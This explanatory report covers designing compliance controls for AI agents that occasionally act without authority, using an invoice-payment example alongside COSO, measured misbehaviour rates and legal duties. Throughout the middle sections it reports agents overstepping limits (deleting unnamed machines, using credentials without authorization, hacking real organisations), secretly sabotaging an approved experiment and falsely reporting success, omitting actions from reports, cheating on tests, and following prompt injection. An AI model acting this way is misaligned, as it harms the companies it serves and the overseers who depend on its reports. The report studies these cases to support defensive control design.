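# Designing compliance control frameworks that assume an AI model will occasionally take unauthorized actions

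## What a compliance control is, and what changes when the model may disobey

A compliance control is a rule, check, limit or procedure that helps an organization keep its work within the law and its own decisions. Examples include requiring a second signature on large payments and comparing a company's books with its bank statement each month. Such controls traditionally deal with employees, who use judgment, sometimes badly, and software, which repeats the same fixed steps every time. Companies now give some of the same work to AI agents, which fit neither description well.

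An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act in other systems as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a next step, the surrounding software turns that plan into an action such as a database query or an email, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task ends. The software can also stop the loop at checkpoints where a person must approve, and an agent with fewer checkpoints has more autonomy.

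### Access and authority

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process 50,000 supplier invoices a year, which is 200 per working day or 25 an hour. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to its purchase order, and prepares the payment. When a supplier writes that its bank account has changed, the agent also proposes a change to the supplier's bank details.

To do any of this, the agent needs credentials for the company's systems. Its access is whatever those credentials technically let it do. Its authority is what the company has decided it may do, which can be narrower. Here the agent's authority ends at proposing new bank details and preparing payments, but its access may well go further. If the accounting system uses a single permission for both reading and editing supplier records, the agent can overwrite an account number that it is only authorized to propose changing.

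An unauthorized action is any action outside the agent's authority, whatever its cause and whether or not it does harm. The cause can be a misread email, a vague instruction or a fraudster's text in an attachment. Overwriting the account number counts even if the new number is correct. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, the US brokerage regulator FINRA similarly warns that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

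*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five foreign partner agencies, describes a hypothetical case similar to the invoice agent. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because each entry carries the agent's trusted identity.

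The agencies' first remedy is least privilege, which means limiting the agent's access to what the task requires. A company no longer has to forbid an action once the agent has no access to it. But access limits can never block every forbidden action. An agent that prepares payments will always be able to prepare a wrong one, because permission settings can't verify that the invoice is genuine.

### Objectives, tolerance and residual risk

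A control objective is the result that controls must secure in a process. For the invoice process, it might be that the company pays only for what it ordered and received, and only into accounts that belong to the supplier. The objective would be the same whether the agent or clerks did the work.

Preventive controls, such as a cap on payment size, stop an unauthorized action. Detective controls find it afterwards, for example when someone compares payments with suppliers' statements and notices that one supplier was never paid. Corrective controls undo or limit the effect, for example by recalling the payment. Prevention usually takes priority, as it does in GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rules the audit office of the US Congress sets for federal agencies, in effect from fiscal year 2026.

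A control can fail because people don't follow it or because its design is faulty. A reviewer who should check every change of bank details may skip some on a busy day. The design is faulty if the reviewer sees only the agent's summary and never the supplier's letter, because then even a reviewer who checks every change carefully can't spot a wrong account number.

Because controls fail, an objective needs a tolerance, which is the stated amount of deviation, loss or delay that it allows. The risk that remains after the controls are applied is the residual risk. A compliance team then assesses whether the residual risk is within the tolerance. A tolerance of zero would not be useful, because no set of controls could meet it.

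### The COSO framework

Most of this vocabulary comes from, or fits into, COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013). COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and financial executives. It first issued the framework in 1992. COSO defines internal control as a process, carried out by the board, management and staff, that gives "reasonable assurance" of reaching objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The framework has five components, detailed in 17 principles.

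| Component | Principles, in short | In the invoice process |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1 integrity and ethical values; 2 an independent board that oversees internal control; 3 structures, reporting lines and authorities; 4 competent people; 5 individual accountability | A named manager owns the agent and answers for what it does |
| Risk assessment | 6 clear objectives; 7 identification and analysis of risks; 8 the potential for fraud; 9 significant changes | The team asks what a forged change of bank details would cost, and looks again when the vendor updates the model |
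| Control activities | 10 controls that bring risk down to an acceptable level; 11 general controls over technology; 12 policies, and procedures that put them into action | Someone other than the preparer releases the payment |
| Information and communication | 13 relevant, good-quality information; 14 internal communication; 15 communication with outsiders | The record of each payment leads back to the invoice and the order |
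| Monitoring activities | 16 ongoing or separate evaluations; 17 prompt reporting of deficiencies | Staff recheck a sample of paid invoices and report what they find |

COSO requires each component and each relevant principle to be both "present", meaning it exists in the design, and "functioning", meaning it continues to exist in daily operation. The components must also work together. One major deficiency rules out the conclusion that the system is effective, however strong the other components are.

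On 23 February 2026 COSO added guidance for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, including those that drive agents. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* page presents it as a practical roadmap built on the existing framework. The guidance has less force than the framework. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), each company has to tailor the guidance, which does not update the 2013 framework or list every risk and control.

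Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, the guidance itself, sort uses of AI by what the system does, since product names change too fast. They arrive at eight capability types:

1. data extraction and ingestion
2. data transformation and integration
3. automated transaction processing and reconciliation
4. workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution
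5. judgment, forecasting and insight generation
6. monitoring and continuous review
7. knowledge retrieval and summarization
8. human–AI collaboration

The invoice agent uses several of these capabilities at once. Reading an invoice is extraction, where the typical failure is a wrong field. Matching supplier invoices to purchase orders is one of KPMG's examples of transaction processing, where its concerns are misclassified items and people who can both configure the system and review its results. Taking an invoice from inbox to prepared payment is workflow orchestration. KPMG warns that a team that assesses each capability separately can miss failures in the handoffs between them, so the team should also review the process from end to end.

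The guidance recommends that controls treat generative AI's outputs as "claims requiring validation", because the technology is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. COSO's earlier guidance on automation dealt with bots that follow predefined rules. If such a bot matched invoices correctly in testing, it would apply the same rule to the same input the next day. A language model might not, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently even when the prompts appear identical. So when the invoice agent reports that an invoice matches an order, the company still needs to check that claim against the order and the delivery record.

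How far a check validates the claim depends on where its information comes from. One example in the guidance is an agent that posts a reconciliation automatically only when its "match confidence" exceeds a validated threshold, and otherwise passes the item to a person. This check is reasonable if the score comes from a separate calculation, or if staff have compared past scores with the true results. It is much weaker if the score is just the model's own statement of how sure it is, because language models frequently misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues note.

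### An instruction in a prompt and a limit at the bank

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. The company writes in the agent's prompt, which the model receives with every task, that the agent must never change bank details itself or prepare a payment above a certain sum. This probably works most of the time. But better wording does not make it a reliable control, because the instruction takes effect only if the model follows it, and the model may not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that agents based on language models "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives".

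Now suppose the company asks its bank to reject any payment from the account above the same sum. The bank's system compares the payment with the limit, so it blocks a larger payment whether the model misread the invoice, acted on a fraudster's text or disregarded the prompt. A fairly good way to sort controls is to ask whether they would still work if the model did the opposite of what it was told. The bank's limit would still work, unlike the sentence in the prompt.

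This holds only if the agent can't raise the limit itself. If its credentials for the banking portal allow that, the company is back to trusting the model. The limit also caps only the size of a single payment. The agent can still send a smaller payment to the wrong account, and unless the bank also caps the daily total, it can make several payments that are each below the limit.

The instruction is still worth including because it tells the model where its authority ends, and without it the agent would presumably exceed that authority more often. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules and, separately, constraints that agents cannot override. COSO's principle 12 draws a similar distinction for people, between policies that establish what the organization expects and procedures that put those policies into action. A prompt is closer to a policy. If a company counts it as the procedure,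 the control fails exactly when the model disobeys, which is the event it is meant to prevent.

### The design assumption

Designers of compliance controls should assume that, over any long period of use, the agent will take some unauthorized actions at a low but unknown rate. The controls must keep the consequences of those actions within tolerance. The agencies give similar advice in a passage quoted by ASIS International, the security professionals' association: organizations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of gains in efficiency.

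The rate is assumed to be low because staff would soon notice a high one. If the agent went wrong on one invoice in ten, staff would see about 20 cases on the first day and the company would withdraw it. The rate is assumed to be unknown because testing before launch measures the agent under test conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A vendor's update can also change the model after testing. Published measurements give some idea of the range, but not the rate for one company's agent.

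Even a very low rate of unauthorized actions matters at this volume. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes one per 10,000 invoices. The company should expect five a year. If every invoice carried the same independent chance, the probability of a year without any would be (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7 percent. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent. Emett and colleagues give the example of a tool that misread the wording of a new supplier template as "no discount", an error that can recur wherever the template is used. Unauthorized actions may therefore come in clusters with long gaps between them, so a quarter without any is weaker evidence of a low rate than it would be if the chances were independent.

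The assumption doesn't imply that the model is hostile, since most of the causes mentioned so far involve no intention. Nor does it mean that every action is suspect. If it did, a person would have to redo all 200 invoices every day, and there would be little point in having the agent.

One could object that a company which assumes its agents will sometimes take unauthorized actions should keep them away from payments altogether. The six agencies come close to this view. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and changing a supplier's bank details hardly qualifies. The objection has force, but the company can partly meet it by giving the agent less to do. Emett and colleagues would have the company first ask whether a simpler technology would work. For invoices that arrive in a fixed electronic format, an ordinary program can compare the price and quantity with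 the order, which leaves the agent with the irregular ones. The company then has to show that the risk from the agent's remaining tasks is within its tolerance, and if it cannot, the agencies' advice still applies to those tasks.

### How companies already treat honest staff

Internal control has always made an assumption about people similar to the one made here about AI models, that they will occasionally take unauthorized actions. COSO's reasons why even an effective system can fail include faulty judgment, simple errors, managers who override controls and employees who collude to get around them. Companies respond with segregation of duties, so that no single person can both carry out and approve a transaction. Even a clerk with a spotless twenty-year record does not release the payments she has prepared. This is not a judgment of her character, because the rule applies to whoever holds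 the job.

The same rule suits the invoice agent, but the agent lacks some of what makes the rule work with people. Staff know things that nobody wrote down, such as that a certain supplier would never change banks by email. FINRA observes that AI agents lack this tacit knowledge and may also lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. A clerk who misunderstands a rule may handle a few dozen invoices before a colleague notices, whereas the agent handles 200 in a day.

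Accountability changes most. COSO's fifth principle is that organizations hold individuals accountable for their part in internal control. A clerk who is tempted to cheat has a job to lose, but the agent does not. The company can hold the agent's named owner responsible, which gives the owner a reason to build good controls but does not deter the model when it prepares a payment. Limits, approvals and checks therefore have to replace the fear of being caught, which helps deter employees.

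## How often AI models act without authority

In published tests, AI agents did something unsafe or unauthorized in anywhere from under 1 percent to about 65 percent of their attempts at tasks. Much of this variation comes from the obstacles the testers set up, so the rates can't be interpreted without knowing what caused the behavior.

### Four causes

Sometimes an agent misreads the scope of its task. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to pay everything outstanding from one supplier, and the agent includes two invoices that the company is disputing. OpenAI gives a real example in the system card (safety document) it published with GPT-5.6. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model, to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model could not find them, it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. It later acknowledged that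 this may have destroyed unsaved work.

An agent can also exceed its authority when something blocks its task. For example, an invoice arrives without a purchase order number, and the agent should pass it to a person. Instead, it attaches the invoice to an older order from the same supplier so that it can finish. In another of OpenAI's internal examples, a job could not read its files, and the model used stored credentials without the user's authorization to get it running again.

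Hostile text reaches the agent through the documents it reads. A fraudster might send an invoice containing an instruction to replace the supplier's account number, which the agent then follows. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Finally, an agent can knowingly breach a limit in pursuit of a goal. The invoice agent has a target to clear its queue by the end of the month. Its records show that one delivery never arrived, but it marks the delivery as received so that it can prepare the payment. "Knowingly" here means only that the agent's written reasoning mentions the limit before the breach, and such reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved. The model secretly made the experiment ineffective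 and then reported that the experiment had completed successfully.

The causes overlap, and a remedy for one can produce another. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a legal review document prohibits changing a set of contracts until the company has notified its clients. To defend against hostile text, the testers also told the agents to ignore commands embedded in documents. In one set-up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the prohibition, classed it as an embedded command, and changed all five contracts. It's hard to say whether this was a misreading or a knowing breach. An invoice agent with a similar rule could ignore a genuine "do not pay" note from the legal department.

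### Rates in simulated office work

The test by Li and colleagues resembles ordinary office work fairly closely. They built working copies of five services (email, chat, calendars, documents and file storage) and ran six models through 44 tasks. Twenty-four of the tasks gave the agent a chance to do harm, for example by forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. After each run, a program compared the databases with their earlier state, so the count doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

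With full instructions, the agents took a harmful action in 7 to 33 percent of the safety runs, depending on the model and the software around it. Each percentage comes from about 120 runs, so the uncertainty is large. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0 to 15 percent. Its rate was low partly because it refused to work at all in some runs, which avoids harm but leaves the work undone. The more capable models were not consistently safer. Li and colleagues caution that they designed the 24 tasks to elicit violations, and that rates on more natural tasks could differ.

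The most relevant numbers for a payment process are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the successor to GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications, such as email and sales software, and deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong by using ambiguous instructions and similar records. Every task could still be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when it must stop and ask the user for approval.

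The policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It is an instruction to the model, much like the prompt that forbids the invoice agent to change bank details. The reduction of about four fifths for Sol is a good reason to write such a policy, but the remaining rate would be unacceptable in a payment process. Real invoices are presumably much easier than these tests, though OpenAI's figures don't measure how much easier.

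### Ordinary errors

An agent can exceed its authority without being attacked or tricked. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simple jobs, such as summarizing a file or fetching a web page, in which the file was missing, the page did not load, or the system denied access. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with such an error (64.9 percent), the agent showed at least one behaviour that the researchers rated medium or high in severity. These behaviours included searching unrelated files, weakening access controls and sending unsolicited emails to strangers. The agents left about half of them out of their final reports to the user.

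The same researchers applied their method to 406 successful runs in which no error occurred. They found one behaviour of medium severity, a rate of about 0.25 percent, and none of high severity.

The 64.9 percent figure needs some discounting. It includes actions that an agent planned or attempted without success, as well as false statements in the final report, which are serious but aren't always unauthorized actions. Several of the agents had unrestricted access to the test computer, which a sensible company would not give to an agent that handles invoices. A language model classified the runs, and a second model that rechecked 150 of the affected runs agreed with it 82 percent of the time on whether such behaviour was present.

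The gap between the two groups of runs is too large to dismiss, even if we discount it heavily. It matters for invoices because errors such as missing order numbers, unreadable scans and nearly identical supplier names are routine. A company that tests its agent only on clean invoices would miss the conditions in which the agent is most likely to improvise.

### Hostile text and knowing breaches

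Models vary widely in how often they follow hostile instructions in the text they read. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a comment in a document told the agent to do something the user had not asked for. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite complied in up to 90 percent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Li and colleagues give the better models little credit for this, because most agents that didn't follow hostile text never reached it.

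Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tested later models for OpenAI with 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated a 27.0 percent chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, and an 8.5 percent chance against GPT-6 Astra. These estimates are more useful here than the success rate for a single attempt because a fraudster can send more than one invoice.

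Governments have started to test for the same problem. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI safety institutes and similar bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They ran two models on 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, with simulated tools and in nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, in others a file contained an instruction to send money or private data to a third party, and in others the request was merely ambiguous, for instance because two recipients had the same name.

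The institutes scored each run as a pass or a fail, but not every fail was an unauthorized action. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in the ambiguous tasks, if it could not operate its tools. The failure rate therefore overstates how often agents took unauthorized actions. The participants treated the scores as secondary because they mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests.

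Lynch and colleagues tested for knowing breaches by running the scenario of the disputed experiment 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized action once. The other ten models never hid one in their 200 runs, although they intervened openly without authorization in some. The behaviour recurs, but these numbers aren't estimates of how often it would happen in a real company, because the researchers searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

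In another scenario, closer to accounting, a fictional founder who was closing his company asked an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy a file of the company's assets. At his request, the agent removed the line that recorded a $35,000 payment to him. In a different run, the same model discovered the problem and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions. Both actions were unauthorized because authority has to come from the company, and neither a manager's request to falsify a record nor an agent's good motive for writing to investors can replace it.

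### Incidents on live systems

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, in 10 of those runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

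AISI ran the tests under permissive conditions, with open internet access, the developers' misuse filters switched off, and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Anthropic replied that such conditions are "not representative of any of our production models", according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). AISI agrees that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

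In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. These breaches all happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do something similar.

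### Ordinary use

Developers publish less about ordinary use than about tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed its staff's real coding sessions with simulated tools, and a monitoring model graded what the agent did next. The second-highest grade covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol earned this grade more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored actual internal use. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

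OpenAI then repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal tasks. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags at that grade or above than Sol. Because the rate rose with one new model and fell with the next, a company whose vendor replaces the model can't assume that the new one will stay within its authority more reliably.

In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Thirteen of the public cases are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Twenty-five of the 44 involve both overreach and some deception. The list can't be used to calculate how often agents act this way, because nobody knows how many runs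 the cases were drawn from, and METR selected the most interesting cases from its own evaluations.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it counts | Provocation | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Safety runs with a harmful action | Tasks designed to elicit violations | Simulated | 7–33% |
| OpenAI, with confirmation policy | Unauthorized transactions | Ambiguous and adversarial tasks | Workplace test environments | 7.4% (Sol), 4.3% (Astra) |
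| Jha and colleagues | Runs with at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour | An ordinary error | Test computers | 64.9% |
| Jha and colleagues | The same | None | Test computers | About 0.25% |
| AISI | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Hard task, filters off | Open internet | 8.2% |
| METR | Known incidents | Mixed, excluding tests meant to elicit misbehaviour | Mixed | 44, no denominator |

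The rate of unauthorized actions depends heavily on whether it is calculated per step, per attempt or per run. Jha and colleagues report 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in the runs with errors, which is under 7 percent, but 64.9 percent of those runs were affected, because a run has many steps and one harmful step is enough to count. Dividing AISI's 19 actions by 122 runs would give about 16 percent, roughly double the share of runs that went wrong. Gray Swan's 8.5 percent for Astra covers 15 attempts, which would be only about 0.6 percent per attempt if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

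Provocation probably matters even more. In the study by Jha and colleagues, an ordinary error raised the share of affected runs more than 250-fold, although that figure is very rough because the error-free group had only one case. Most of the other tests have no unprovoked comparison group.

Simulated systems can make the rate of unauthorized actions look higher or lower than it is. An agent that recognizes a test may behave more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nothing seems to be at stake. OpenAI mentions both possibilities in the GPT-5.6 card. Some doubt remains with live systems, because AISI can't be certain when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

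The last difference is how the incidents were detected. Li and colleagues could compare every database before and after each run, but a company rarely has such a complete record of what should have happened. At AISI, a general security alert led staff to one run, and they found the other affected runs by going back through the full set. METR's list contains only incidents that somebody noticed and described. METR observes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an incident where an agent erased the evidence would be much less likely to reach the list.

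### What a company can infer

None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for a particular company's risk assessment. If the 7 percent from Li and colleagues applied to the invoice agent, the agent would take a harmful action on 3,500 invoices a year, or 14 every working day. But that figure comes from tasks designed to go wrong, with different tools and limits. The agent's actual rate could also be higher than 7 percent, because it may meet situations that no tester included, and its authority may be narrower than anything in the tests.

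A model's score of zero on a misbehaviour test doesn't justify assuming it will never act without authority. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and an opportunity to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to cheat in 55.4 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI calls this limited evidence about other tasks. The news site Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, was not encouraged when specific misbehaviours fell from a high rate to nearly zero.

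The tests are more useful for deciding where to look. Invoices with missing or contradictory information deserve more attention than clean ones, as do tasks that span several systems. Li and colleagues found harmful actions about 10 percentage points more often in multi-system tasks, though those tasks may simply have been harder. The company should also expect the agent's account of its work to be incomplete. This weakens the argument that staff would soon notice a high rate, because they would notice only the actions that leave a visible trace. An invoice attached to the wrong order may look normal until someone checks it against the delivery record.

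To estimate the actual rate, the company needs to use its own invoices. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar approach for chatbots. Developers replay real conversations with a new model, use the share of misbehaviour to forecast the rate after release, and later compare the forecast with what happens. The company could replay last year's invoices with the payment tools disconnected. This would at least reproduce its usual mix of errors, although confirming a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of trials.

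### From a rate to a yearly count

The five cases a year in the earlier illustration are the expected number, N × p, where N is the number of invoices the company processes in a year and p is the probability that the agent takes an unauthorized action on any given invoice. If unauthorized actions on different invoices are independent, the chance of at least one case in the year is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

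The example company has N = 50,000. Both of the following rates are assumptions, and no study has measured either of them for invoices.

- At 1 in 10,000, the rate in that illustration, the 5 expected cases come to one every 50 working days, and the chance of at least one in the year is 99.3 percent.
- At 1 in 1,000, it should expect 50 cases a year, or one per working week. At least one is practically certain.

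The expected number of cases, N × p, stays the same even if the cases cluster, but the formula for the chance of at least one case assumes they are independent. If the agent still averages 5 cases a year but they come in batches of 10, as they might with the misread supplier template, the company would have one batch every two years on average. If the batches arrive at random, the chance of any case in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. About six years in ten would have no cases, but a single batch could produce ten wrong payments in the same week. A compliance team that plans for one case every couple of months would be unprepared for that.

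The rate p must be for the same kind of action that N counts. For example, the company should not apply a rate per invoice to changes of bank details, which are far rarer and far more costly when they go wrong. It should estimate that rate separately. The formulas also count all unauthorized actions, including those nobody finds. If five occur in a year and the company's checks find half, its records will show two or three.

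## What the law requires when an AI model exceeds its authority

Nobody can sue or fine an AI agent, because the law does not treat it as a person. The company that uses the agent is generally responsible for its actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on Air Canada's website had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812.

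Whether the company has broken the law depends on the kind of duty the law imposes. Some laws forbid an outcome, others require reasonable precautions or particular steps, and others set a deadline for reporting what went wrong. The kind of duty also determines whether a control objective may include a tolerance.

| Kind of duty | What counts as a breach | Room for a tolerance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
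| Result | The forbidden outcome, even if controls were good | None for the outcome | US sanctions |
| Reasonable care | Controls weaker than the law considers reasonable | Yes, if the company can justify it | US financial reporting |
| Process | A required step that the company skipped | For errors in the outcome, but not for skipping the step | EU rules on high-risk AI |
| Notification | A late or missing report | Up to the deadline | Notice of a data breach |

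### Duties of result: US sanctions

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organizations that US companies may not deal with. The ban also covers any business at least 50 percent owned by listed persons, even if its name isn't on the list. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalize a company for paying a blocked supplier even if the company had no reason to know the supplier was blocked. Criminal liability requires a willful violation.

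Civil liability is therefore the same whether a clerk or an AI agent made the payment, and whether or not the agent ignored an instruction to check the list. OFAC already applies this rule to ordinary software errors. In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 to settle a case in which its screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO", a developer in its records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the spelling on OFAC's list. Apple had continued to host the developer's apps and make payments for them.

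Good controls matter mainly when OFAC sets the penalty. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions, the maximum civil penalty per violation is either twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The Treasury set the fixed sum at $377,700 in January 2025. OFAC's enforcement guidelines then give a base penalty that depends on whether the case is egregious and whether the company reported it voluntarily. If the invoice agent paid $40,000 to a blocked supplier, the base penalties would be:

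| | Company reported it voluntarily | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $20,000 (half the transaction) | $50,000 (the scheduled amount for a transaction of this size) |
| Egregious | $188,850 (half the maximum) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

OFAC adjusts the base penalty for other factors, including the quality of the compliance program at the time of the violation. Under its 2019 *Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, OFAC can also consider an effective program when deciding whether a case is egregious. For the $40,000 payment, an egregious finding raises the base penalty more than sevenfold if the company did not report the violation. OFAC also gives recklessness heavy weight in that decision. A company that relied on a prompt to screen suppliers, despite published tests showing that agents sometimes disregard prompts, would probably have trouble arguing that it was not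 reckless.

The company can't write an objective that allows a few payments to blocked suppliers each year. It can set tolerances for the controls that guard against these payments, such as how many hours old its copy of the sanctions list may be. Some risk will remain because screening can miss a hidden owner, and the company is still liable if that happens.

### Duties of reasonable care

In the US, Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies with registered securities to keep accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that transactions follow management's authorization. The Act defines this as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". Controls can therefore meet the standard even if they miss some unauthorized transactions, provided that a prudent manager would accept that level of failure.

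Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its internal control every year, usually against COSO's framework. Management can't call its controls effective if they have a material weakness, which means a reasonable possibility that they will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A company can therefore have a material weakness without having misstated anything. For a large company, five small wrong payments by the invoice agent would hardly be material, but letting the agent overwrite any supplier's account number without a second check might be a material weakness, even if the agent has never done so.

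In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on nine listed companies that had together lost nearly $100 million to emails from people posing as executives or suppliers. One company paid eight invoices worth $1.5 million after receiving forged paperwork to change a supplier's bank details. It discovered the fraud when the real supplier complained that it had not been paid. The SEC brought no charges, but it warned companies to consider such frauds when designing their accounting controls. An AI agent that proposes changes to bank details is vulnerable to the same fraud.

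The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to the invoice agent, at least where suppliers are sole traders whose bank details are personal data. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. In December 2023, in a case that followed the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate. But the organization has to prove that they were appropriate, so it needs records of its risk assessments and tests from before the breach.

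FINRA's Rule 3110 requires brokerages to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law. The rule refers to supervising people, so a firm has to supervise an AI agent through the staff who deploy it and review its work. FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) confirms that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses generative AI for supervision should also have policies on the tool's accuracy and reliability.

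US prosecutors consider the same kind of evidence when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which is guidance rather than law, has them ask whether the program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The September 2024 version adds questions about AI, including whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes and how quickly the company can detect and correct bad decisions. The department accepts that misconduct doesn't by itself show that a program was ineffective.

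What counts as reasonable depends partly on what a company could foresee. The tests and incidents of 2026 are public, so a company would now find it difficult to argue that an agent's unauthorized action was a complete surprise. Those tests and incidents don't establish which controls are enough, and regulators have published few decisions about AI agents that would.

### Duties of process

Some rules prescribe steps and leave the acceptable number of errors open. The most detailed binding example is the EU AI Act (2024), which regulates certain uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 26, a company that uses such a system must:

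- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident

Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that an amending law has moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

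Paying suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so the invoice agent is probably outside these rules. But the classification depends largely on what a system is for, so the rules would apply if the company also used the agent to rank job applicants.

US bank supervisors have moved away from prescribing steps, at least for models. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the new guidance. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software. It therefore covers neither a bank's invoice agent nor a fixed payment limit that restrains the agent. The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the statistical models it covers.

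Banks must still control their agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, a commentary by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote in which the supervisors leave it to each bank's risk management to set controls for tools outside the guidance. General duties of safe and sound banking also still apply. The agencies planned a request for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, which could lead to more specific guidance.

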